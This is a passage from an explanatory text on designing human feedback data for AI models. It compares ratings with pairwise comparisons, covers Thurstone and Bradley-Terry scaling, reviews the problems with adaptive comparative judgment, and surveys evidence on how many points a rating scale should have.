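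There is little evidence that polarity affects measurement quality. DeCastellarnau found one analysis in which unipolar scales were somewhat more reliable, and reports that some people are reluctant to choose negative options. A mismatch between the attribute and the scale affects response styles but has no clear effect on measurement quality. She found no study of a bipolar scale applied to a unipolar attribute, such as "completely unimportant" to "completely important". Dykema and colleagues also cite an analysis of US survey items in which unipolar questions were more reliable, but those items included many agree/disagree statements, so that format may explain part of the difference.

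### Changing the task and training models on the results

To learn whether such choices matter for AI, researchers have to test their effect on a trained model. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern and others, 2023), the tweet-labeling study, did this. According to Eckman's slides on the study, about 900 raters recruited online each labeled 50 tweets from a pool of 3,000, using one of five versions of the task. Every tweet received three labels in each version, or about 45,000 labels in total. The team then trained two kinds of language model separately on each version's labels for 2,250 tweets and kept the other 750 for testing.

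Using two screens instead of one produced higher labeling rates and better models. The five versions also differed considerably in the models' predictions and in how quickly performance improved with more data, according to a summary for the 2024 *Conference on Foundations and Advances of Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, hosted by Destatis, Germany's statistics office. Raters labeled later tweets less often in all five versions, so changing the layout did not remove that order effect.

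It is less certain why two screens produced more labels. Eckman and colleagues compare the single screen to a "select all that apply" question, on which people tend to tick the first reasonable option and move on. Separate questions make people consider each label, but they also invite acquiescence, and either effect would raise the number of labels. The better models are evidence that people considered each label, but this evidence is inconclusive because the tweets had no agreed correct labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* calls for similar experiments on tasks that have them.

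*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper about building reward models, tested how the information and tools given to raters affect preference data. The same raters compared pairs of responses under three conditions. In the first, they saw only the conversation and the two responses. In the second, they also saw guidelines and notes, generated by a language model, on the type of request and the attributes a good response should have. In the third, they followed the full protocol, which added search engines and other language models. Judgments from all three conditions improved an existing reward model. The gain was smallest in the first condition, 1.1 points in the second, and 3.2 points in the third.

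Each condition used a different subset of the data so that raters wouldn't remember pairs. Reward models trained on the three subsets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points. The 1.1-point gain with the guidelines is not much larger, so their effect is less certain than that of the full protocol. The second condition also added several kinds of information at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of defining a good response.

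Clear criteria may also matter because raters' preferences are less settled than developers assume. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), raters failed to notice when researchers had swapped their recorded preferences. The paper recommends requiring raters to state their criteria before they choose. This recommendation is untested, since the experiments covered only how well people and models detect swaps and how swapped labels affect reward models.

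## Rating one response or comparing two

After wording the question well, the designer must choose between absolute ratings and comparative judgments. The best-known argument for comparisons comes from Alastair Pollitt, who directed research at the exam body Cambridge Assessment. He reasoned that a judge's personal standard cancels out in a comparison, as Kimbell (2021) recounts in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*. A lenient rater may think both answers are good and a strict one may think both are poor, but they can still agree on which is better.

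Comparing two responses helps most when different raters would otherwise score them. If one rater scores both, as in HelpSteer2, her leniency already cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. But she still has to use the numbers consistently from one hour to the next, which people do badly.

### From choices to a scale

Comparisons produce only a list of winners. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), worked out how to turn such a list into scores. A person who compares the same two things repeatedly doesn't always pick the same one, and Thurstone concluded from this that perceived quality fluctuates. A rater might find the tenant's answer clear, then find it a bit thin an hour later.

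Each response therefore has an average perceived quality, called its scale value $S$, and a standard deviation $\sigma$ that measures how much the perception varies. Thurstone spaced the scale so that the perceptions of any one response follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). For a single rater, the normal distribution is part of how the scale is defined, not an assumption about her mind.

Now suppose the rater sees responses A and B, and perceives qualities $a$ and $b$ at that moment. She picks A if $a - b$ is positive. The difference between two normally distributed quantities is itself normal (strictly, if they vary jointly in the usual way). Its mean is $S_A - S_B$ and its standard deviation is

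$$\sigma_{AB} = \sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two fluctuations. The chance that she picks A is the share of this distribution that lies above zero:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{S_A - S_B}{\sigma_{AB}}\right)$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Researchers observe the proportion of choices and want the distance, so they run the formula backwards. If $x_{AB}$ is the $z$ value that corresponds to the observed proportion, then

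$$S_A - S_B = x_{AB}\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

This is the law of comparative judgment. It applies to choices without ties.

A rater in a generous mood sees more merit in both responses, which makes the correlation $r$ positive. But a very good response can make the one beside it look worse, which makes $r$ negative and exaggerates the distance between them. Thurstone expected both effects to be small for complicated things such as handwriting samples.

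The full law has too many unknowns to solve because each pair of items could have its own correlation. Thurstone listed five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. Case V, the simplest, assumes that $r$ is zero and that every item has the same $\sigma$. The distance between A and B is then $1.4142\,x_{AB}$ in units of $\sigma$, or $x_{AB}$ in units of the standard deviation of the difference. Thurstone thought Case V suitable for "rather coarse scaling" and expected a version with slightly unequal standard deviations to be more useful.

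The law also describes one person who judges each pair many times, whereas raters of model outputs usually judge a pair once and developers pool their choices. Thurstone considered pooling safe unless prejudices for or against particular features split the group, as opinions about disclaimers split the psychiatrists.

The Bradley-Terry model replaces the normal curve with a very similar logistic one, so the logarithm of the odds that A wins equals the difference between the two scores. Like Case V, it assumes that perceptions of every response are equally noisy. Lambert calls it the backbone of reward modeling in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. One reason for its appeal, according to Hamilton and Tawn (2024) in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, is that it is the only model of its kind in which, once the pairings are known, the number of wins per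 item contains all the information the comparisons provide about the scores.

Counting wins often works almost as well as fitting the statistical model. *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* (Jones, 2025) reanalyzed published studies and found that using win counts lowered reliability and validity in only about a fifth of cases. Counts can't replace a reward model, because a response in the training data often appears in just one pair, so the reward model has to learn from many pairs what winning responses have in common.

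### Testing the scale on a third pair

Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 75% of the time, and B to C 60% of the time. With the standard deviation of the difference set to 1, the distances from A to B and from B to C are the $z$ values for those percentages. The scale can then be used to predict how often raters will prefer A to C.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 75% | 60% | to be predicted |
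| Distance, Thurstone Case V | 0.674 | 0.253 | 0.927 |
| Distance, Bradley-Terry | 1.099 | 0.405 | 1.504 |
| Predicted rate, Thurstone Case V | | | 82.3% |
| Predicted rate, Bradley-Terry | | | 81.8% |

The Bradley-Terry numbers are about 1.6 times as large because they are in a different unit, but the predictions are practically the same. Multiplying odds of 3 to 1 by odds of 1.5 to 1 gives odds of 4.5 to 1.

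Raters might actually choose A over C 60% of the time, or 97%. With few judgments, the difference from the predicted rate could be chance. Even if 100 raters judge each pair, a gap of up to about 12 percentage points is unremarkable, since all three observed rates are uncertain. A larger gap means that a single scale doesn't fit these answers.

One possible reason is that raters notice different things in different pairs. Suppose C gives the wrong deadline, A gives the right one and B gives none. C's error is easy to miss next to B, but when C is compared with A, the rater sees two conflicting deadlines and checks more carefully, so A wins far more than 82% of the time. Raters may also weigh tone in one pair and accuracy in another, or different kinds of raters may have judged different pairs. If C beats A, the preferences form a cycle and no set of scores can reproduce them.

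Case V can predict preference rates closely even when the distances it assigns are wrong, so a close match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example in which perceptions of B vary one and a half times as much as those of A, and perceptions of C one and a half times as much as those of B. Judges prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B equally often, so Case V would treat the two distances as equal, but the distance from B to C is one and a half times the distance from A to B. Case V would also predict that C beats A 87% of the time. The true rate is about 85%, so comparing C with A would hardly reveal the mistake.

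Unequal noise is likely in practice. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar different language models' outputs are, collected 25 ratings from 1 to 5 for each response, and the spread of those ratings varied substantially between responses. Some of that variation may come from the scale, since ratings can't spread out much around an average of 4.9. But if raters really disagree about a response, its win rates move toward 50%, and a reward model will treat it as closer in quality to the responses it is compared with than it is.

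### Experiments that tried both formats

The most careful test used words rather than model outputs. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had online workers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases are. In one version, 20 workers rated each term on a nine-point scale from −4 to 4. In the other, called best-worst scaling, workers saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. These two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons. If a rater picks A as the best of four answers to the tenant and D as the worst, only the order of B and C is unknown. A term's score is the percentage of times workers chose it as best minus the percentage of times they chose it as worst.

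Both versions used the same number of judgments, about 64,000. Kiritchenko and Mohammad split each version's judgments into random halves, scored the terms separately from each half, and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many judgments.

The gap was much wider for phrases whose positivity is hard to judge. For 83 positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings. These phrases probably differ little in how positive they are, but that would lower the correlation for both formats. When workers rated the same term again, between a few minutes and a few days later, they gave a different score in 37% of cases.

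A highly reliable ranking can still be wrong, and nobody knows how positive "nothing wrong" really is. The two methods agreed closely on the full list (a correlation of 0.93) but not on the negated phrases.

The evidence for model outputs is thinner. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted one model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write work at three levels of quality for each of 30 legal tasks. An attorney with more than 30 years of experience reviewed several ways of producing such differences and judged this one realistic. Practicing lawyers then made 1,530 comparisons and gave 1,539 scores using rubrics, which list specific criteria that add or subtract points.

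Comparisons recovered the intended order much better than rubrics did. The rank correlation with that order, averaged across tasks, was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. On a measure based on single judgments, the figures were 0.669 and 0.542. Individual lawyers therefore often disagreed with the intended order, and much of the strong result comes from pooling around 50 comparisons per task. Comparisons also took less than half as long as rubrics.

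The study provides little evidence for choosing between a comparison and one overall score, because a rubric differs from an overall score. A lawyer who works through a list of criteria can't give credit for a strength that isn't on the list. The study also used prompts to create the three levels, and prompts that make a model write worse may produce differences that are obvious at a glance. Work by human associates could differ in subtler ways that a rubric catches better. Rubric scores also let someone check later which criteria a response failed.

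Comparing two responses is not always faster than rating one. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took about 10 seconds whether they rated image captions or compared them, and they spent much of that time reading. The difference in time was not significant, but raters agreed more when comparing. The study suggests that comparing saves more time when the judgment needs more thought.

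It would settle more to test long answers directly, comparing one overall score per response with one choice between two responses and checking both against an independent measure of quality. *Artificial Hivemind* has some of the data for this, since people gave both ratings and preferences for its responses.

### What a comparison costs

Kiritchenko and Mohammad counted one best-worst judgment as equal to one rating, although it requires picking the best and worst of four items. This hardly matters for single words, but it does for 300-word responses. Their figures imply that best-worst scaling saves time, at a reliability of 0.95, only if each judgment takes less than about 3.3 times as long as a rating, and reading four long responses takes about four times as long as reading one.

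A choice also discards information, because it records only that A won and not roughly how much better A seemed to the rater. When two answers are equally good, a choice carries about 64% ($2/\pi$, a standard result in statistics) of the information about the gap that the rater's exact perceived difference would carry. So if raters could put their perceptions into numbers without error, scoring 100 such pairs would give as much information as about 157 choices. Comparisons can do better than scores only because raters make errors when they turn a perception into a number. The size of these errors depends on the scale and the raters, so neither format is always better.

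If nearly everyone prefers response A to response B, collecting more votes on that pair wastes effort because each vote adds very little information. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that A wins. The gap in this table is the difference between the two responses' Bradley-Terry scores, in logits.

| Gap in score | Chance that the better item wins | Information, relative to an even pair |
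|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.67 | 66% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 60% |
| 2.5 | 92% | 28% |

Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalyzed 101 datasets from several disciplines and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. Verhavert and others had earlier analyzed 49 education studies and recommended 10 to 14 comparisons per item for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90.

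Each comparison involves two answers, so if 100 answers each appear in ten comparisons, raters make 500 choices but read 1,000 answers, counting repeats. They would read the same number if ten raters scored every answer. Under the Spearman-Brown formula, ten scores per answer give a reliability of 0.91 if a single rater's reliability is 0.50, and 0.79 if it is 0.27. These figures come from different materials, so they don't show that rating takes less work than comparing. But when reading takes most of the time, the number of judgments is a misleading measure of raters' effort.

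### What a comparison can't show

Bradley-Terry scores reflect only differences, so they can't show whether either answer to the tenant was any good. This is tolerable in training, where the aim is to move the model toward better answers, but it is a serious problem for anyone deciding whether a system is good enough to give tenants advice.

The scores also don't measure how much a difference matters. Thurstone's scale is based on how often people notice a difference, so an obvious but trivial one produces a large distance. If A and B are identical except for a glaring typo in B, A might win 95% of the time. If B instead contains a subtle legal error that costs the tenant her deposit, A might win only 55% of the time because most raters miss the error.

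Raters also normally compare only responses to the same request, so the data don't connect the advice to the tenant with, say, an answer about a recipe. A reward model will score both, but whether a 2.1 means the same for each depends on how the model happens to generalize.

The obvious fix is to collect a little absolute information alongside the choice. After picking the better answer, the rater can say whether it is good enough to send to a tenant, which takes a few seconds because she has already read it. The comparisons can also include a few reference answers of known quality, so that a score of 1.5 can mean "clearly better than the answer our lawyer called barely acceptable". According to Lambert's lecture, almost everyone trains on pairwise choices, reduced to a winner and a loser, and keeps ratings as supplementary data.

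### Choosing each pair from earlier results

Since close pairs carry the most information, it makes sense to use early results to find them. Pollitt built this idea into adaptive comparative judgment, a method for marking school work. Kimbell describes its main trial, part of a project at Goldsmiths, University of London. Pupils in 17 schools produced 357 electronic portfolios, each recording about seven hours of design work, and 28 judges, mostly teachers, compared them in pairs. The software worked as follows:

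1. In the first round it paired the portfolios at random, and each winner got a point.
2. In rounds two to four it paired portfolios with the same number of points, as in a Swiss chess tournament. This sorted them into five rough bands, from no wins to four.
3. It then estimated a score for every portfolio from all the results so far, using the same kind of model as Bradley-Terry.
4. For the next round it looked for pairs about 0.67 logits apart, where the better portfolio should win two times out of three. It also balanced how often each portfolio appeared and avoided showing a judge the same pair twice.
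5. After each round it estimated all the scores again, and it repeated steps 4 and 5 until it met its conditions for stopping, which took 17 rounds in this trial.

The judges made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of all possible pairs. Pollitt reported a reliability of 0.95. The figure is a scale separation reliability (SSR), which estimates how much of the variation in scores is real:

$$SSR = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2}$$

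$SD$ is the standard deviation of the estimated scores, and $MSE$ is the average of their squared standard errors. The portfolios had an $SD$ of almost 3 and a typical error of 0.67, which gives a reliability of about $(9 - 0.45)/9 = 0.95$. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 essays and 23 judges in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*.

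These numbers are far higher than a single examiner usually achieves, but they are based on many more judgments. Each portfolio appeared in about 19 comparisons on average, while in ordinary marking only a teacher and perhaps a moderator would see it. If a single marker had a reliability of only 0.50, the average of 19 such markers' scores would also have a reliability of 0.95.

### Why the reliability figure was too high

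Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, simulated adaptive sessions and obtained reliabilities above 0.8 even from random data, where the true reliability is zero.

Random results can look orderly. If judges tossed a coin for every pair, a few portfolios would win their first four comparisons by luck. With random pairing, their next opponents would come from the whole range, including portfolios that had lost every time. The lucky portfolios would lose about half of these comparisons, and their scores would fall back toward the average.

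Adaptive pairing instead matches lucky portfolios with other lucky ones. They still win half the time, as the model predicts for two strong portfolios, so these results don't lower their inflated scores. The estimated scores stay too spread out, which makes $SD$ too large, and the formula above then overestimates reliability.

One way to check the SSR is to have two independent teams judge the same work. The correlation between their scores directly estimates how reliable one team's scores are. Kimbell reports that in two mathematics studies the teams' scores correlated at 0.86 and 0.87, close to the SSR of about 0.9. In a study of essays for the International Baccalaureate, though, the SSR was 0.95 and the correlation was only 0.64.

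Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, measured the inflation on English essays from a national exam for 16-year-olds. An adaptive session gave an SSR of 0.97. They also had every essay in a subset compared with every other, so that the strongest and weakest met directly, and used the results to see how far the adaptive scale had stretched. The corrected reliability was 0.82. A session with random pairs gave 0.70. (Their later figures were 0.84 and 0.72.)

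The adaptive session was still more reliable after the correction. But *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, which used the same 150 essays, shows that separate sets of examiners judged the two sessions, so part of the difference may come from the examiners rather than the pairing. The higher reliability also did not bring higher validity, since the scores from random pairs correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks for the pupils' work.

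### Replies and remedies

The company that ran the software took the criticism seriously. In 2018, Rangel-Smith and Lynch published simulations with 100 items and varying degrees of adaptivity. They confirmed that adaptivity inflated the SSR, especially in the first ten rounds and when judges were inconsistent. They also found that with expert judges, an adaptive session reached a given true reliability about ten rounds sooner than a random one. They advised against pairing the closest items, and recommended keeping a gap of at least 1.5 to 2.5 logits between paired items and not trusting the SSR before 12 to 15 rounds.

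When Kimbell put this to Bramley in 2020, Bramley accepted that a gap of 1.5 logits and at least 15 rounds would remove the bias, assuming a realistic spread in quality, which he took to be a standard deviation of 1.9. But he asked whether adaptivity was still worthwhile, since random pairs give a secure result with somewhat more judging.

His question is fair, because the remedy gives up much of the efficiency that adaptivity was meant to provide. At a gap of 1.5, a comparison carries at most 60% of the maximum information, compared with 90% at the original 0.67. Random pairs carry about 50% on average if quality follows a bell curve with the spread that Bramley considers realistic, so the repaired method is only about a fifth more efficient than random pairing. The advantage grows if the items differ more, since random pairing then produces many lopsided pairs. Kimbell answers that adaptivity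 is a matter of degree and designers should adjust it to suit the job.

Hamilton and Tawn try to keep the strong version and correct the statistics. Software for comparative judgment normally adds a small penalty to the estimates, partly because an item that wins every comparison would otherwise get an infinite score. In their simulations of 100 items and 20 rounds, all four penalties worked well with random pairs. With Swiss-style pairing, only one reduced the bias, and it was not the one in common use. They also propose a bootstrap correction, which estimates a method's bias by rerunning it on artificial data. They report that this correction removes most of the bias under different pairing schemes.

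In practice, people have mostly been cautious about adaptive pairing. Hamilton and Tawn report that No More Marking, the largest platform for comparative judgment, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. Kinnear and colleagues say that many researchers now avoid adaptive pairing. They themselves consider SSR a reasonable stand-in for agreement between independent groups of judges, but recommend a threshold of 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7.

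### Adaptive pairing in rankings of language models

Ranking language models by asking people to choose between their replies takes many judgments. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support, used 42,000 comparisons to rank 16 models and human writers, with 15 people judging each pair of replies. Choosing pairs carefully can reduce the number of judgments needed. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper by Chiang and others on the Arena leaderboard, describes a system that favors pairs of models for which another vote would most reduce the uncertainty in the ranking.

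The danger is smaller for a large leaderboard than for a school exam. Exam software scores hundreds of items from about 20 comparisons each, so a lucky streak in the first rounds has lasting effects. A leading model on a public leaderboard collects thousands of votes, so a lucky streak has little effect on its score. A new model also mostly meets models whose scores are already well established, so chance results inflate the spread of scores less. Arena also chooses pairs by uncertainty rather than by similarity in strength.

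Leaderboards publish a margin of error for each score rather than an SSR, but the margins can have a related flaw. The usual formulas treat the pairs as fixed in advance, even though an adaptive rule chooses them based on earlier results. The resulting error is probably small for models with thousands of votes, but it could matter when a model is new and its rank attracts the most attention.

The school results apply almost unchanged to a small private evaluation. If a team compares 40 versions of a prompt and each version gets 15 adaptive comparisons, a reliability of 0.9 from its software would be weak evidence that the ranking is reliable. With so few items, random pairing doesn't take much more work. If the team still wants adaptive pairing, it can have a second group of raters repeat the whole exercise, with pairs chosen from that group's own results, and check whether the two rankings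 agree.

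## Choosing the number of scale points

On a two-point absolute rating scale, raters can separate helpful answers from unhelpful ones, but they can't show that one helpful answer is better than another. More points allow finer distinctions if raters can tell neighboring points apart and a 4 means the same to them next week as it does today.

Raters often don't have an exact position to report. Alwin and Krosnick (1991), in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, draw on the social psychology concept of the latitude of acceptance, the region of a scale that a person would find acceptable as an answer. A rater might think an answer is between decent and good. On a five-point scale that region may fall within one point, so she gives a 4 every time. On a 20-point scale it may cover four points, and she picks one of them more or less at random. Fine distinctions also take effort. Maitland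 (2009), in *How Many Scale Points Should I Include for Attitudinal Questions?*, warns that people faced with too many points may round their answers or take the first plausible option.

### What a coarse scale loses

The information lost by using too few points is easy to calculate for an ideal rater. Suppose helpfulness is normally distributed across responses, and a rater who perceives it perfectly uses a two-point scale, splitting the responses at the median. The top half averages 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, and the bottom half averages 0.80 below it. If each response is scored as the average of its half, the correlation between the scores and true helpfulness equals the standard deviation of the scores, measured in standard deviations of true helpfulness. Both scores are 0.80 from the mean, so the correlation is 0.80.

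With five equally frequent categories, the averages are −1.40, −0.53, 0, 0.53 and 1.40, and the correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1.40^2 + 0.53^2 + 0^2 + 0.53^2 + 1.40^2}{5}} \approx 0.95$$

Scoring the categories 1 to 5 instead lowers this only to 0.94.

Real raters perceive responses imperfectly. If half of the variance in a rater's perceptions reflects real differences between responses, even ratings on an infinitely fine scale would correlate with the truth at only $\sqrt{0.5} = 0.71$. On any coarser scale, the rater's correlation is the ideal rater's multiplied by the same factor.

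| Points (equally frequent) | Perfect perception | Half of the variance is real | A quarter is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 11 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Most of the benefit of adding scale points comes from the first few. Going from five points to eleven adds about 0.03 for a perfect rater and 0.02 for the noisy raters.

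Rater noise that does not depend on the number of scale points makes extra points less useful but never harmful. A longer scale does worse only if the extra points themselves make raters less consistent, and a small effect is enough. When half of the variance in a rater's scores reflects real differences between outputs, the gain from using seven points instead of five disappears if the extra points lower that share from 0.50 to 0.48.

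Adding raters usually improves reliability more than adding scale points. Under the same assumptions, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of about 0.72 on a five-point scale and 0.73 on a seven-point scale. Adding a fourth rater on the five-point scale raises reliability to 0.77.

The calculation also assumes that raters use every point equally often, which they rarely do. Suppose 70% of responses get a 5, 20% get a 4, and the lowest three points get 5%, 3% and 2%. Even if raters perceive helpfulness perfectly, the correlation between their ratings and true helpfulness is then only 0.80, the same as for a two-point scale split at the median. HelpSteer2's coherence scores, which are mostly near the top of the scale, probably have this problem.

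Bunching also produces ties, which matter when developers turn ratings into preferences. If the scores of two responses are unrelated and raters use all the points equally often, the responses tie 20% of the time on a five-point scale and 14% on a seven-point scale. With the lopsided scores above, they tie 53% of the time. More points would break some of these ties, but only if raters used them.

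### One group of people, eleven scales

Preston and Colman (2000) reported the most cited experiment on scale length in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*. They asked 149 people, mostly undergraduates, to think of a store or restaurant they had visited and rate its overall quality from 0 to 100. The participants then rated five aspects of the service, such as promptness, on each of eleven scales in random order. Ten of the scales had from 2 to 11 points, and one had 101. Only the endpoints were labeled, "very poor" and "very good". One to three weeks later, 129 of the participants filled in the questionnaire again.

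| Points | Test-retest reliability | Correlation with the overall rating | "Easy to use" (0–100) | "Let me express my feelings" (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 79 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 81 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 82 | 52 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 84 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 82 | 69 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 83 | 76 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 77 | 73 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 74 | 79 |

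Preston and Colman recommend 7, 9 or 10 points and consider the popularity of five-point scales "less justified". Their data are stronger evidence against very short scales than against five-point scales. The two-point and three-point scales were significantly less reliable than those with 6 to 10 points, but the difference between five and seven points was not significant. The scales' correlations with the overall rating did not differ significantly. People answered the same five questions eleven times in a row, so some may have remembered their answers and translated them from one scale to the next, which would make the scales look more alike than they are. The overall rating used a 101-point scale, which may have favored the longer scales slightly.

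One result suggests that scales can be too long, since reliability was significantly lower with 101 points than with 8 or 9. But the formats also differed, because people wrote down a number on the 101-point scale instead of circling one. Other issues with comparing such fine scales to ordinary ones are better discussed with sliders.

### Surveys that asked the same people three times

Alwin and Krosnick estimated the reliability of 96 attitude questions from five US national surveys, each of which interviewed the same people three times. Three interviews make it possible to separate real change from random error, because real change lowers the correlation between the first and third answers more than the correlations between neighboring interviews, while random error lowers all three alike. Questions with more options tended to be more reliable, with some important exceptions. However, the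 number of options was not randomly assigned, and questions with different numbers of options also covered different topics. Since topic was strongly related to reliability, Alwin and Krosnick call the influence of question design "somewhat ambiguous".

Alwin's later analysis of more than 300 questions found that reliability did not rise steadily with the number of scale points. According to Maitland, two-point scales were the most reliable overall, followed by those with four, five and nine points, while six- and seven-point scales were less reliable. Among unipolar scales, those with four and five points were the most reliable.

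It is surprising that two-point scales were the most reliable, because random error and coarse categories together should make short scales less reliable. One explanation is that a two-point question asks only for the direction of an opinion, which people may know much better than its strength. High reliability then means that people report the direction consistently. This isn't enough for feedback data, because raters may agree almost perfectly on whether the tenant's answer is helpful and still provide no information about which of two helpful answers is better.

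### Agree/disagree scales get worse after five points

The clearest evidence against long scales comes from agree/disagree statements. *Choosing the Number of Categories in Agree-Disagree Scales* (Revilla, Saris and Krosnick, 2009) analyzed four multitrait-multimethod experiments from the European Social Survey, covering more than 45,000 people in 23 countries. They include the two experiments on immigration that also compared agreement statements with item-specific questions. Near the end of the interview, random groups answered the same statements on scales of different lengths. The table gives average quality (reliability times validity) for each topic and overall.

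| | 5 points | 7 points | 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of immigration | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| How many immigrants to allow | 0.50 | 0.46 | not tested |
| Life and relationships | 0.54 and 0.58 (two layouts) | 0.42 | not tested |
| Openness to the future | 0.60 | not tested | 0.49 |
| Average quality | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Average reliability | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Average validity | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

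The averages overstate the drop from five points to seven, because the topic with the highest quality is included in the five-point average but not the seven-point one. Across the three topics that had both lengths, quality fell by about 0.11 on average rather than 0.14. Only one experiment compared seven points with eleven, so it is hard to say whether the decline continues after seven.

Reliability hardly changed, and nearly all the loss was in validity. Revilla and colleagues think that with more points, people's personal habits in using an agreement scale affect their answers more.

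Such habits can also make two qualities look more closely related than they are. Revilla and colleagues give an example in which the true correlation between two opinions is 0.40. With the average reliability and validity for five points, the observed correlation would be 0.39, close to the true value, but 0.18 of it would come from the shared scale and only 0.21 from the opinions. With seven points, the observed correlation would be 0.48, of which 0.32 would come from the scale. If someone rated the tenant's answer for helpfulness and clarity on two long agreement scales, the ratings could be spuriously linked in the same way.

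The experiments have a serious flaw, which Revilla and colleagues acknowledge. The five-point scales had a label on every point and the longer ones had labels only at the ends, so the labels could account for some or all of the difference. Using estimates from an earlier meta-analysis, Revilla and colleagues calculate that labeling every point would raise the quality of the seven-point scale only from 0.39 to 0.42. This correction is uncertain because the studies they cite have conflicting results on whether labels help at all. The safest conclusion is that a fully labeled five-point agreement scale gives better data than a longer one labeled only at the ends. The journal version (Revilla, Saris and Krosnick, 2014) keeps the advice to use five points.

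### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement about the best number of scale points comes from whether studies used agreement statements or item-specific questions. DeCastellarnau reports that, in studies that separated the two formats, the quality of agreement scales did not improve beyond 5 points, while the quality of item-specific scales kept rising between 7 and 11. Asensio Manjon and colleagues therefore recommend 6 to 11 points for item-specific questions and no more than 5 for agreement statements.

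The meta-analyses of multitrait-multimethod experiments mostly pooled agreement scales with item-specific scales, and they reached different conclusions. DeCastellarnau lists one by Scherpenzeel and Saris that favors 5 to 7 points and one by Saris and Gallhofer that favors 11. Because agreement scales get worse as points are added, Revilla and colleagues suspect that the pooled results understate how much item-specific scales gain from extra points. They had too few experiments on item-specific scales to test this.

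Saris and Gallhofer also disagree with other researchers about why answers vary on long scales. According to Maitland, they argue that people with the same opinion may express it with different numbers, and that this is a difference in calibration rather than random error. To address this, they recommend labeling the ends of the scale with unmistakable extremes, such as "completely" rather than "very". In feedback data, such differences matter mainly when different raters score the responses being compared.

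Studies also differ in whether they examine one question or the sum of many. A person who answers five two-point questions can get any of six totals. Adding up the answers restores some of the detail that each question loses and partly cancels random errors. Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity of Rating Scales*, simulated answers to 30 questions, varying the number of respondents and how strongly the questions correlated (0.2 to 0.9). They concluded that a scale needs at least four points and gains little beyond seven. A team that collects one helpfulness score per response has no other questions to make up for a coarse scale. But simulated respondents don't get tired or forget what a 6 means unless the programmer builds that in, so simulations tend to overstate the benefits of long scales.

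Some older experiments found that scale length had no effect. Preston and Colman mention one by Matell and Jacoby, who compared scales with 2 to 19 points and found reliability and validity unrelated to length. Preston and Colman also describe a study by Bendig that measured agreement between raters, which is closer to judging model outputs than most survey research is. Agreement stayed about the same from three points to nine and fell at eleven.

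### How many points to use

Most reviews recommend about five to seven points. Maitland reports that Krosnick and Fabrigar reached that conclusion based on both reliability and validity. Menold and Bogner's *Design of Rating Scales in Questionnaires* (2016) gives the same advice, partly because such scales are easier to label. Other reviews, listed in online notes titled *response options*, suggest five to nine or five to eight points, and one recommends five for unipolar questions and seven for bipolar ones. Menold and Bogner also cite studies in which quality rose steadily with the number of points. They count Preston and Colman's study among these, although in that study gains leveled off at about seven points and reliability fell slightly after ten.

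These recommendations come mainly from studies of people reporting their own opinions, a few questions at a time. Raters of model outputs may score hundreds of responses. Practice might help them use more points consistently, or fatigue might prevent it. Comparing existing feedback datasets doesn't show which happens. HelpSteer uses five points, InstructGPT seven and PRISM a hundred, but these projects also differ in their prompts, raters, instructions and filtering. To isolate the effect of the number of points, researchers would have to randomly assign raters to shorter or longer versions of one scale, have them score the same responses, and compare the results with an outside criterion, such as a lawyer's check of the advice to the tenant.

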